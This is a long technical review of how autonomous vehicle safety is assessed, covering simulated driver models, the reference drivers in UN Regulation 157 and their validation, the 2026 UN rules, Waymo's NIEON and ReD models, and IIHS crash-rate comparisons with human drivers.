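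*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites TeraSim, a generative simulator for finding unsafe events that test designers have not anticipated. Such a simulator could reveal a new kind of crash, but estimating its frequency would still require evidence from real roads.

### Calibrating vehicles and traffic together

Crash rates also depend on how often the automated vehicle gets into each situation. Fitting a driver model to pairs of cars does not make these frequencies realistic. If too few simulated cars cut in, for example, even a perfect model of how people respond to a cut-in will rarely be used. Fitting only the overall traffic flow is not enough either, as the German motorway jams showed.

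*A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrates traffic flow and then driver behaviour, using data from the automated vehicle's own sensors. The method first adjusts how many vehicles enter from each road until the automated vehicle's average speed and the density of the traffic around it match the recording. It then adjusts how individual vehicles follow and change lanes to match the spread of behaviour, such as the range of distances over which drivers change lanes. Earlier methods that calibrated both tried to reproduce every recorded path exactly, so the simulated drivers followed a script.

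Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so the method uses orthogonal arrays, which are balanced selections of test cases. With three entry roads and three traffic levels on each, there are 27 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pairing of levels on any two roads.

Hu and colleagues report that the method reproduced interactions between vehicles 83.5% more accurately and made calibration 76.8% more efficient. Accuracy across the vehicle and traffic measures together improved by 51.9%. These are gains over other approaches, one of which was no calibration, so they do not measure how much error remains. The remaining error could matter a great deal, since in a 2024 study that the paper cites, a 20% error in reproducing interactions led to an error of up to 135% in the safety result.

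Better calibration of this kind should make the number of cut-ins and close approaches in a test more realistic. It cannot establish how often a driver fails to respond to one, because the calibration targets are still features of ordinary driving.

### Building crashes from uneventful driving

Developers of emergency braking systems have a related problem because they need many crashes to test a system on, and detailed records of real ones are scarce. They can create more by removing the driver's braking from a recording in which no crash happened. Olleja and two co-authors did this with German drone recordings and found that the resulting crashes were too mild and that the method misstates how much a safety system helps.

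Besides the drone recordings, they used 211 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of volunteers driving their own cars. They applied two emergency braking systems to the resulting artificial crashes and to reconstructions of real crashes in Germany. One system considered only braking. The other also checked whether the driver could comfortably steer away, so that it would not brake unnecessarily. Both prevented a larger share of the artificial crashes than of the real ones, so a developer who relied on the artificial crashes would overstate the systems' benefit.

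The crashes made from everyday driving were the easiest to prevent. Crashes made from near-crashes left the driver about as little time as real crashes did, but the cars hit each other at lower relative speeds.

When the lead car brakes gently, the follower's safety system has more time to prevent a crash, and the crash would be less severe. If a car is following 20 metres behind another at the same speed and doesn't react when the leader brakes at 2 m/s², they collide after 4.5 seconds at a relative speed of 9 m/s. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s², they collide after 2.4 seconds at 17 m/s.

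Olleja raises the same doubt about traffic simulations whose driver models are based on everyday driving data, and cites the 2021 Michigan paper as an example. A model fitted to the German recordings would have few examples of hard braking to learn from. The Michigan recordings cover far more driving, but the 2021 simulation limits braking to 4 m/s², so it is open to the same criticism.

The thesis also states that no traffic-simulation study appears to have validated the severity of its crashes. This overlooks the work of Yan and colleagues, who compared simulated crash severity at the Ann Arbor roundabout with police reports, but the criticism holds for faster roads. Olleja mentions a possible way forward in extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of rare extremes from the less extreme events in a data set. It would probably work better for crashes that resemble recorded near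 misses than for those in which a driver runs into a stationary queue.

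## The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

Estimating how often an automated vehicle will crash is hard, but a regulator can ask instead whether a good human driver would avoid a collision when another car cuts in at a given distance and speed. The answer to this narrower question does not depend on how often such cut-ins happen. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach for automated lane keeping on motorways. One of its annexes describes two driver models, neither of them the IDM, that can set the pass mark.

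An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes while the person behind the wheel, who must stay ready to take over, does something else. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes Regulation 157 as the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey. The current text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows such systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have the two directions of traffic physically separated. The maximum speed for these systems rose from 60 km/h in the original version to 130 km/h in the version in force since January 2023.

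### What the system must avoid

The annex covers three dangerous situations. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly moves into the lane just ahead. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third, the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

For some dangers, the regulation sets a fixed limit that involves no human driver. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It must also avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and left too little room. If a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever:

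time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The rule uses the time to collision at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. It applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes up 8.3 metres of that gap, and the other 3.5 metres allow for a delay of 0.35 seconds.

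Where the regulation sets no fixed limit, for example when a car cuts in and then brakes, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. Manufacturers and authorities may use the two modelled drivers as guidance. If the modelled driver crashes in a simulated scenario, the collision counts as unpreventable, although the regulation expects automated systems to avoid some of these collisions too.

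The regulation also uses the competent and careful driver to define unreasonable risk, which is an overall risk higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that one could measure this risk in many ways, including accident statistics and records of rule violations. The two modelled drivers are not enough to compare overall risk, because they respond to only three kinds of emergency.

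### Why neither driver is a car-following model

In everyday traffic, people make continuous small adjustments, much as a controller would. In an emergency, the situation is unfamiliar and they have to choose one action quickly and carry it out. In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues therefore model a driver who switches from continuous control to a reaction. They cite earlier work that identifies reaction time and reaction strength as the main quantities to model.

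The two reference drivers in Regulation 157 have no desired speed or preferred gap, so they could not drive along an empty motorway. The simulation gives them a starting speed and position, and they do nothing until a danger appears, then brake after a delay. Neither can steer to avoid a collision.

The IDM would be a poor standard for sudden events because it has no reaction time. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in ahead of one travelling at 30 m/s. If the IDM controlled the second car and the brakes could slow it at 9 m/s², it would brake fully at once and avoid a collision if the gap were at least 5.6 metres. Any human driver would need a much larger gap. With the IDM as the reference driver, many collisions that no human could prevent would count as preventable.

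The first of the two driver models in the regulation came from Japan. According to Wang and colleagues, its designers ran experiments in which trained drivers performed emergency braking, and took the model's settings from the results.

### The first model: a fixed delay, then hard braking

In a cut-in, the first modelled driver responds in four steps:

1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
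2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. If the time to collision is under 2 seconds, the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. Otherwise the driver waits until it is.

Suppose again that the two cars are travelling at 20 and 30 metres per second, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. It shrinks by 11.5 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres more before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone, and more than half of that is gone before braking starts.

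The delay is the same however quickly the other car moves across. If a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, its side is 10 centimetres past the lane marking when the modelled driver starts to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, its side is already 1.25 metres past.

For fast cut-ins, the fixed limit is therefore stricter than the modelled driver. Suppose the gap is 12 metres when the swerving car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the marking. The system must avoid a collision, because the gap is just above the limit of 11.8 metres. But half a second earlier, when the car left its wandering zone, the gap was only 17 metres, and the modelled driver needs 21 to avoid a collision. A manufacturer could not use the first model to excuse such a crash. For the slow drift, the modelled driver is stricter than the fixed limit, because it can cope with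 a gap of only about 6 metres when the wheel is 0.3 metres past the marking.

The two-second threshold in step 4 suits the original speed limit better than the current one. At closing speeds above about 93 km/h, a driver who waits for the threshold brakes too late. Such a closing speed could occur if a car left a crawling queue and moved in front of one travelling at 130 km/h.

In a cut-out, the 0.4 seconds start when the car ahead has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. In the braking scenario, they start when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 m/s². The regulation's examples go up to 60 km/h and assume a time gap of two seconds. In these examples, the modelled driver avoids every stopped vehicle that a cut-out reveals and every car ahead that brakes at up to 9.8 m/s².

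### The second model: braking early and gently

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who slows down early and so seldom needs an emergency stop. Mattas and colleagues developed it at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The modelled driver can therefore brake in proportion to the danger.

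The model first checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. The other car must be ahead, slower, and moving sideways fast enough to reach the driver's path before the driver has gone past. If these conditions are met, the model evaluates two things the other car might do.

One is to brake as hard as it can, at 7 m/s². After a delay of 0.75 seconds, the driver could then stop in time from the following gaps:

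gap for comfortable braking = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

gap for hard braking = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7)

Here u is the driver's speed and w the other car's, in metres per second. Comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and hard braking 6 m/s². The 2 metres at the end of the first formula is the distance left between the cars when both have stopped. When u is 30 and w is 20, the two gaps are 108 and 69 metres.

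The regulation adds 2 metres to each of these distances before comparing them with the actual gap. The first therefore counts the standstill distance twice, as *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which still uses the model, points out. The driver does not respond at gaps above 110 metres and brakes at 4 m/s² below 71 metres. Between the two, braking increases linearly as the gap shrinks and is 2.1 m/s² at 90 metres, for example.

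When comfortable braking would not be enough even if the other car held its speed, the driver brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s², depending on how short the gap is. In the example, this harder braking begins at gaps below 20 metres.

The table gives the gaps at which each modelled driver responds when travelling at a steady 30 metres per second. It leaves out the reaction delays.

| Speed of the car cutting in | First model brakes below | Second model starts to brake below | Second model brakes harder than 4 m/s² below |
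|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 10 m | 94 m | 7 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 110 m | 20 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 123 m | 39 m |
| 10 m/s | 40 m | 132 m | 65 m |

The second driver never brakes harder than 6 m/s², compared with 7.6 for the first, so its advantage comes entirely from starting sooner.

Mattas and colleagues argue that other models treat a driver's reaction as all or nothing and so leave out anticipation. In their simulations, anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. They also applied four models, including the two now in the regulation, to drone recordings of German motorways, and judged their own the most suitable for distinguishing preventable from unpreventable scenarios.

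*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reports that, in the same recordings, the fuzzy model often braked unnecessarily for cars in the next lane that never crossed the marking.

This follows from the formulas. A driver closing at 10 metres per second on a car 90 metres ahead needs about 10 seconds to pass it. If the cars are 1.7 metres apart sideways, a drift of 0.17 metres per second is enough for their paths to cross in that time, and drivers drift that fast without meaning to change lanes.

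The modelled driver can also brake much harder than necessary. If the other car is 45 metres ahead and only 5 m/s slower, a similar drift makes the modelled driver brake at 4 m/s², although 0.3 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. The IDM is similarly harsh, and with the settings from 2000 it would brake at 4.8 m/s² if the car actually moved into the lane.

### Both drivers in 38 near-crashes

Recordings of everyday traffic can show that a modelled driver overreacts, but they contain few events that would show that it reacts too late. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman found no earlier test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran such a test using cut-ins from SHRP2, an American study of volunteers driving their own cars.

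An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the 685 cut-in events that matched its search. After several rounds of selection, 38 near-crashes remained. The selection removed events in very slow traffic, on bends or with poor video, and those that did not look dangerous. It also removed events in which the driver steered away instead of braking, or in which distraction had contributed.

Olleja and colleagues then used counterfactual simulation:

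1. Reconstruct the other car's path by drawing a box around it in the video from the front camera.
2. Find the moment when the human driver started to slow down, and keep the car at a constant speed from then on.
3. Let one of the modelled drivers take control when it would brake.
4. Leave the other car's path as it was, and record whether the two collide.

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
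|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Events in which the other car was still wholly in its own lane when braking started | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first modelled driver braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events in which it responded. The second braked earlier than the person in 28 of 38.

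Without any response from the driver, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision. Only those 24 show whether a driver can prevent a crash, and the first model failed in three of them, or 13%. With so few events, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 32%. But a competent and careful driver should hardly ever crash in situations that ordinary people survived.

In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, the condition in which a fixed delay does the most harm. In three other events, none of which ended in a collision, the first modelled driver never braked, because the time to collision was still above two seconds after the delay and then rose as the other car accelerated.

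The second modelled driver braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Yet when the model braked, the other car's lateral position was usually much the same as when the human drivers braked. Olleja and colleagues infer that the model was responding to small sideways movements well before the lane change began.

They conclude that the first model seems "neither competent nor careful" and that the second may be too careful.

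### How good the 38 drivers were

The evidence is stronger against the first model than against the second, because the people in the sample were probably not especially careful. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. SHRP2 also found most of its near-crashes by searching for hard braking and similar signs, so drivers who slowed early and gently would seldom have appeared in the data. A competent and careful driver should therefore have responded sooner than these people, but the first model responded later than they did.

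Some of the half-second delay may come from how the researchers timed the human response. They counted it from when deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which a driver can produce just by lifting off the accelerator. The first model goes straight to hard braking, so some people may have eased off early but braked no sooner than the model did. However, this would not explain the three crashes.

By the same reasoning, the second model's braking 0.7 seconds earlier than these particular people is not in itself a fault. The better evidence against the model is that it brakes for cars that stay in their own lane, as it did on the German motorways.

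Because the sample contained no crashes, it can show that a modelled driver fails where people succeed, but it cannot show where a good human driver would fail too, which is the boundary a reference driver has to locate. The study also covered only cut-ins, drivers who braked, and American roads, whereas the regulation applies across Europe and beyond. Cut-outs and sudden braking have yet to be tested in the same way.

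A system that matches the first modelled driver could pass and still crash where people do not, although the fixed limit for cut-ins partly prevents this. If the second modelled driver is the reference, a collision may count as preventable only because that driver started braking seconds earlier, in response to a drift that a careful person would have ignored. The test is then too strict. This is the safer error, but Olleja and colleagues warn that a system that braked like the second model could annoy its passengers and surprise drivers behind.

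The regulation requires a system to avoid the collisions that the modelled driver avoids, but not to brake when that driver does. An automated system with faster reactions could brake later and still pass.

The pass mark depends on the choice of driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* shows that it also depends on how the tester parameterises the three scenarios, and that this effect differs between driver models and test criteria.

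Olleja and colleagues recommend making the reference driver's response depend on urgency, for example by using the other car's sideways speed. They also suggest considering Waymo's reference driver, which responds to surprise.

### The human standard in the 2026 rules

The rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover city streets as well as motorways. One of the two texts is a global technical regulation, which Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes as the joint work of China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives those countries six months to object. The UN Regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth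 of them do, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

The competent and careful human driver remains the standard, but manufacturers seem to have more freedom than under Regulation 157 to decide how to model that driver, or whether to model one at all. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal from May 2026 for text explaining the standard in the UN Regulation. Under the proposal, each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the competent and careful level, taking national differences into account. It could use a reference driver or an approach based on behaviour. Such a text would make little sense if the regulation prescribed a particular driver model.

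A practical reason for this freedom is that city driving involves junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, whereas Regulation 157 needs reference drivers for only three motorway situations. Weber and colleagues modelled one urban scenario, in which a vehicle crosses from the right, and needed a simulator experiment with 24 people to set the model's parameters. They expect that covering every relevant scenario would take tremendous effort.

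Anyone modelling a driver at junctions also has to decide how the driver should steer, which doesn't arise in the motorway models because they never steer. In studies cited by Weber and colleagues, drivers often swerved in the direction the crossing vehicle was moving, apparently by reflex, and so steered into danger. A model would sometimes have to make this mistake to be realistic, though presumably not if it is meant to represent a competent driver.

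Simulation can supply only part of the evidence under the new rules. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation tools and show that the tools are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

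If a manufacturer's evidence depends on simulated human drivers, the demand for credibility should cover those drivers too. According to UN News, manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, which provides a later check.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar human standard. It requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain. A reference driver could help assess the first aim. Assessing the second requires crash records, because it depends on safety across all traffic, including crashes caused by careless drivers.

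Xinhua reports that China's own mandatory standard builds on the global regulation and adds technical requirements for Level 3 automation, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no such help within set conditions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang Xuemei, 2026) says that by late June 2026 the drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval. The standard sets safety baselines for different levels of automation and introduces standardised test scenarios. A fixed reference driver is easier to use with standardised scenarios than with a safety case that each manufacturer designs for itself, because every system faces the same cut-ins.

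## Waymo's modelled attentive driver and its crash record

Researchers have compared Waymo's robotaxis with NIEON, the company's model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, and with the crash record of human drivers in the same cities. NIEON sets a higher standard for reacting to danger, but the human crash record covers much more of what driving involves.

### When the clock starts

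The first reference driver in UN Regulation 157 has a fixed reaction time. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear, and is measured from the moment events first contradict what the driver expected.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, explain why the starting point for measuring response time matters. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights call for no sudden response. If that car then stops much harder than expected, measuring from when the brake lights came on would give a long and meaningless response time.

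Their method has four steps:

1. Write down what the driver expects, for example that the car ahead will keep going, and the alternative, that it is braking and a crash is imminent.
2. Find the first visible sign that contradicts the expectation. Brake lights count if the road ahead is clear, but not if there is a queue in view.
3. Find the moment when the danger is unmistakable. For a car ahead, this is when its image on the driver's retina is widening at 0.05 radians per second.
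4. Take the time between these two moments, the ramp-up time, and calculate:

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart, when the leader unexpectedly brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader is 1.8 metres wide, its image reaches the threshold after 0.8 seconds, and the modelled driver responds after 1.0 second. If the cars are 30 metres apart, the image reaches the threshold after 1.8 seconds, and the modelled driver responds after 1.5 seconds.

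The two numbers in the formula come from 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2, the American driving study. Two analysts marked the moments by hand, using the video and the measured growth of the image of the vehicle ahead. Engström and colleagues left out 14 events in which the driver had looked away and one in which the driver was drowsy.

Ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response time among these 36 drivers. NIEON uses the average response time for a given ramp-up time, so it represents a typical attentive driver. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.05 is "somewhat arbitrary" and that they chose it partly because it made the formula fit well.

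They also tested the formula on four simulator experiments. Average response times ranged from 1.04 seconds, when drivers were close behind a leader that braked hard, to 3.16 seconds, when they had a time gap of 2.5 seconds. The formula gave 0.94 and 2.36 seconds for these two conditions. It explained 62% of the variation between the four averages, while a fixed response time would have explained none. This is encouraging but is based on only four averages.

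### Braking and swerving

The response-time formula covers only when the driver reacts, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, added manoeuvres based on crashes and near-crashes. NIEON's braking builds up to 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds. In the example with cars 15 metres apart, this driver stops with about 1.4 metres to spare. The same driver would hit the car ahead with a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds, which a well-known review proposed in 2000 for signals such as brake lights.

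NIEON can also swerve while braking. It steers towards a point 4 metres to one side, with a sideways acceleration of up to 6.4 m/s². The researchers simulated braking alone, a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right, and ruled out any swerve that left the road or hit a fixed object.

NIEON takes over from Waymo's system only when the danger appears, at the speed and position that system had chosen. The comparison therefore isolates the emergency response, but it cannot show whether Waymo's system approaches hazards too fast. If Waymo's car failed to slow for a vehicle edging out of a side road, NIEON would start from the same excessive speed.

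### Fatal crashes in Chandler, replayed

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police records, without knowing who would use the results. After the researchers excluded crashes involving unsuitable vehicles or roads, 72 remained.

The researchers then ran counterfactual simulations, replacing one of the original drivers with Waymo's system. In 52 simulations it replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes by not repeating that action. In 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. In three others, another vehicle ran into the back of the simulated Waymo car, and the researchers classed these crashes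 as impossible for it to prevent.

That left 16 conflicts that needed emergency action. Only in these did Scanlon and colleagues compare the system with NIEON.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Collisions avoided at junctions | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path. In three, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded sooner.

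A difference of two collisions in 16 is small. The injury results are more consistent, since the system had the lower risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. But Scanlon and colleagues tested only one NIEON response time in each conflict. In half of its failures, NIEON responded too late to do anything, so changing the response time by a few tenths of a second could change how many collisions it avoids.

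The published response-time formula also covers only rear-end conflicts. All the collisions occurred at junctions, for which Waymo fitted other formulas to additional data, and the study does not give their values. An outsider therefore cannot check whether NIEON responded too slowly in the cases that decided the comparison.

### From NIEON to ReD

The engineering society SAE International published Scanlon and colleagues' study in April 2026, with its results unchanged. The study still tests Waymo's software as of 2022.

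Marking surprise by hand is slow and partly subjective. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes ways to compute how far another road user's behaviour departs from what was expected. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a fully automated successor to NIEON called Reference Driver, or ReD (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly represents when a person reacts, whereas ReD also chooses the manoeuvre and can act early enough to stay out of danger.

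The research behind ReD is joint work with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe a simulated driver that works roughly as follows:

1. It judges the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size and growth of its image, and does not notice very slow growth.
2. It imagines many possible movements of the other vehicle. It favours lawful ones until the vehicle breaks a rule.
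3. While its current plan seems likely to end badly, surprise accumulates.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans. It picks the one that best balances safety against keeping its speed, staying in lane and avoiding harsh control movements.

Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour when the car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car drifts across the road. They then tested the model, with the same parameters, in a third situation, where a car turns into the driver's path at a junction.

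In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, the other car heads almost straight for the driver. Most of the people who faced this in a British simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. Uncertainty in its prediction of the other car's path kept it from finding an escape in time. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

ReD is impressive as a description of people but more doubtful as a pass mark. Waymo presents it as a "careful and competent" driver, although the researchers tuned it to reproduce what ordinary participants did, including their crashes. The crash rate was lower with more planning, which suggests that a better driver could have avoided some of these collisions. If the pass mark is typical human performance, an automated vehicle that crashes in the same situation would still pass.

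### A company's own yardstick

Both models are open to the objection that Waymo helped to build the standard and then used it to judge its own vehicles. Its researchers chose the near-crashes, the thresholds and the simulator. These choices don't show that they favoured Waymo's system, and some worked against it. For example, they gave each part of the system a processing delay that the part exceeds only 5% of the time.

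It helps that Waymo has published its methods and worked with a university. It has also released the new model's research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check whether the modelled driver is too slow or too clumsy. They still cannot repeat the comparison without Waymo's driving software. For an independent test, an outside body would need to choose the scenarios and the reference driver and have access to the system under test.

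### What counts as a crash

Using crash records avoids the problem of modelling a driver, but crashes must be counted in the same way for people and machines. A federal order requires American companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact. People leave more than half of all crashes unreported, so a direct comparison would make almost any automated vehicle look dangerous.

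The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, dealt with this by reading the reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents on private property, those with a person driving, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

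The three researchers accepted an answer when at least two of them agreed on it, and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a human driver.

Teoh and colleagues drew their human baseline from police-reported crashes in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They left out motorways, where driverless Waymo vehicles did not yet operate. Waymo's vehicles had covered 50 million miles (80 million km) without a driver, and people had driven 222 billion miles.

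In the table, the expected number is the human crash rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 91% fewer | 63% to 98% fewer |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 22 | 40% fewer | 65% fewer to 3% more |
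| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 59 | 61% fewer | 41% to 74% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 27 | 85% fewer | 60% to 94% fewer |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 19% more | 62% fewer to 269% more |
| Injury | 14 | 74 | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |

The overall result is strong, and the result for hitting the vehicle ahead is striking, although it rests on only two crashes. The figure for being hit from behind is less certain because its interval includes no difference. The rows for rear-end crashes cover only those with two vehicles, and in 13 of these 15 crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo car. That proportion is high mainly because Waymo's vehicles so rarely hit the vehicle ahead, so it is weak evidence that people find driverless cars hard to follow.

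In September 2026 Waymo gave a newer figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the one for police-reportable crashes, because serious crashes are a much narrower group.

### How far the comparison holds

Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 incidents involving driverless Waymo vehicles as too minor. But Waymo's crash rate would still be below the human rate unless about 139 of those incidents (45%) should have been counted as reportable.

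The mix of cities has little effect on the comparison. Phoenix accounts for more than half of Waymo's mileage but less than half of the human mileage. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city reduces the difference from 68% to 67%.

The difference in road types is a more serious concern. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. No one has published the mileage by speed limit, so the study could not adjust for this. The human data also covered whole urban areas, with Oakland included in San Francisco's, while Waymo's vehicles operated in smaller zones.

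In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may be responsible, which is plausible because the human rate there was only about half the rate in Phoenix. Dense city traffic may also contribute. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this is based on two crashes.

The injury figure is low partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles had nobody inside to be injured. The difference remains after adjusting for this. Of the 33 occupied vehicles, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury. At that rate, all 64 crashes would have produced about 29 such cases, compared with about 85 expected at the human rate.

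None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none over that distance.

The results apply only to Waymo because the other companies with driverless vehicles on the road did not publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate.

### How high the bar should be

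In Streetsblog USA, Ren Zaro Fitzgerald accepts that Waymo beats human drivers but calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also write that beating the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by impaired and distracted drivers, does not make a vehicle safe.

Scanlon and colleagues made a similar case for NIEON. They argued that drivers in fatal crashes are often distracted, drowsy or drunk, so doing slightly better than they did is a low standard. They also argued that a person who always reacted as well as the average driver would crash much less often than average, because much of the human crash rate comes from moments when people react far worse than usual.

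The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices, sees the opposite double standard. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins objects that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves, which found that introducing automated vehicles when they are slightly better than human drivers would do more good overall than waiting until they are much better.

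These positions conflict less than they seem to. The average crash rate is the right comparison for judging whether replacing human drivers with a fleet of automated vehicles would reduce crashes, assuming that the fleet does not add much traffic, but not for judging whether a particular crash was acceptable. If a robotaxi hits a child whom any attentive driver would have avoided, its low crash rate elsewhere does not excuse the failure. A regulator can reasonably require both a low overall crash rate and a competent response in each foreseeable emergency.

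The 68% figure does not show how Waymo's vehicles compare with an attentive person. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that the vehicles do better partly because they do not get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, do not speed. If sober, attentive and law-abiding people have 68% fewer crashes than the average driver, they are as safe as Waymo's vehicles. In 16 simulated emergencies, Waymo did only slightly better than NIEON, its model of an attentive driver.

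### What crash records can and cannot replace

Crash records reflect the lapses that the IDM leaves out, at their real frequency, so nobody has to estimate how often drivers look at their phones or fall asleep. They also reflect the effects of merging, junctions and bad weather, where these occur on the roads in question. For judging a fleet already in service, they are a much better human baseline than simulated drivers whose crash rates depend on the modeller's assumptions.

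Crash records are available only after vehicles have been on the road. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study took more than three years to accumulate, and the software changed during that time. A developer needs to assess a new version's safety before releasing it. Waymo (2022) describes using tests against NIEON, among other methods, to help judge whether its system was ready to operate without a human driver in parts of Arizona and San Francisco, and later to evaluate new software.

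A good record in Phoenix also cannot establish how the same system would cope with motorways or snow, or how another company's system would perform in Phoenix. Keeping the record up to date is laborious, and Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage and crashes in a standard form.

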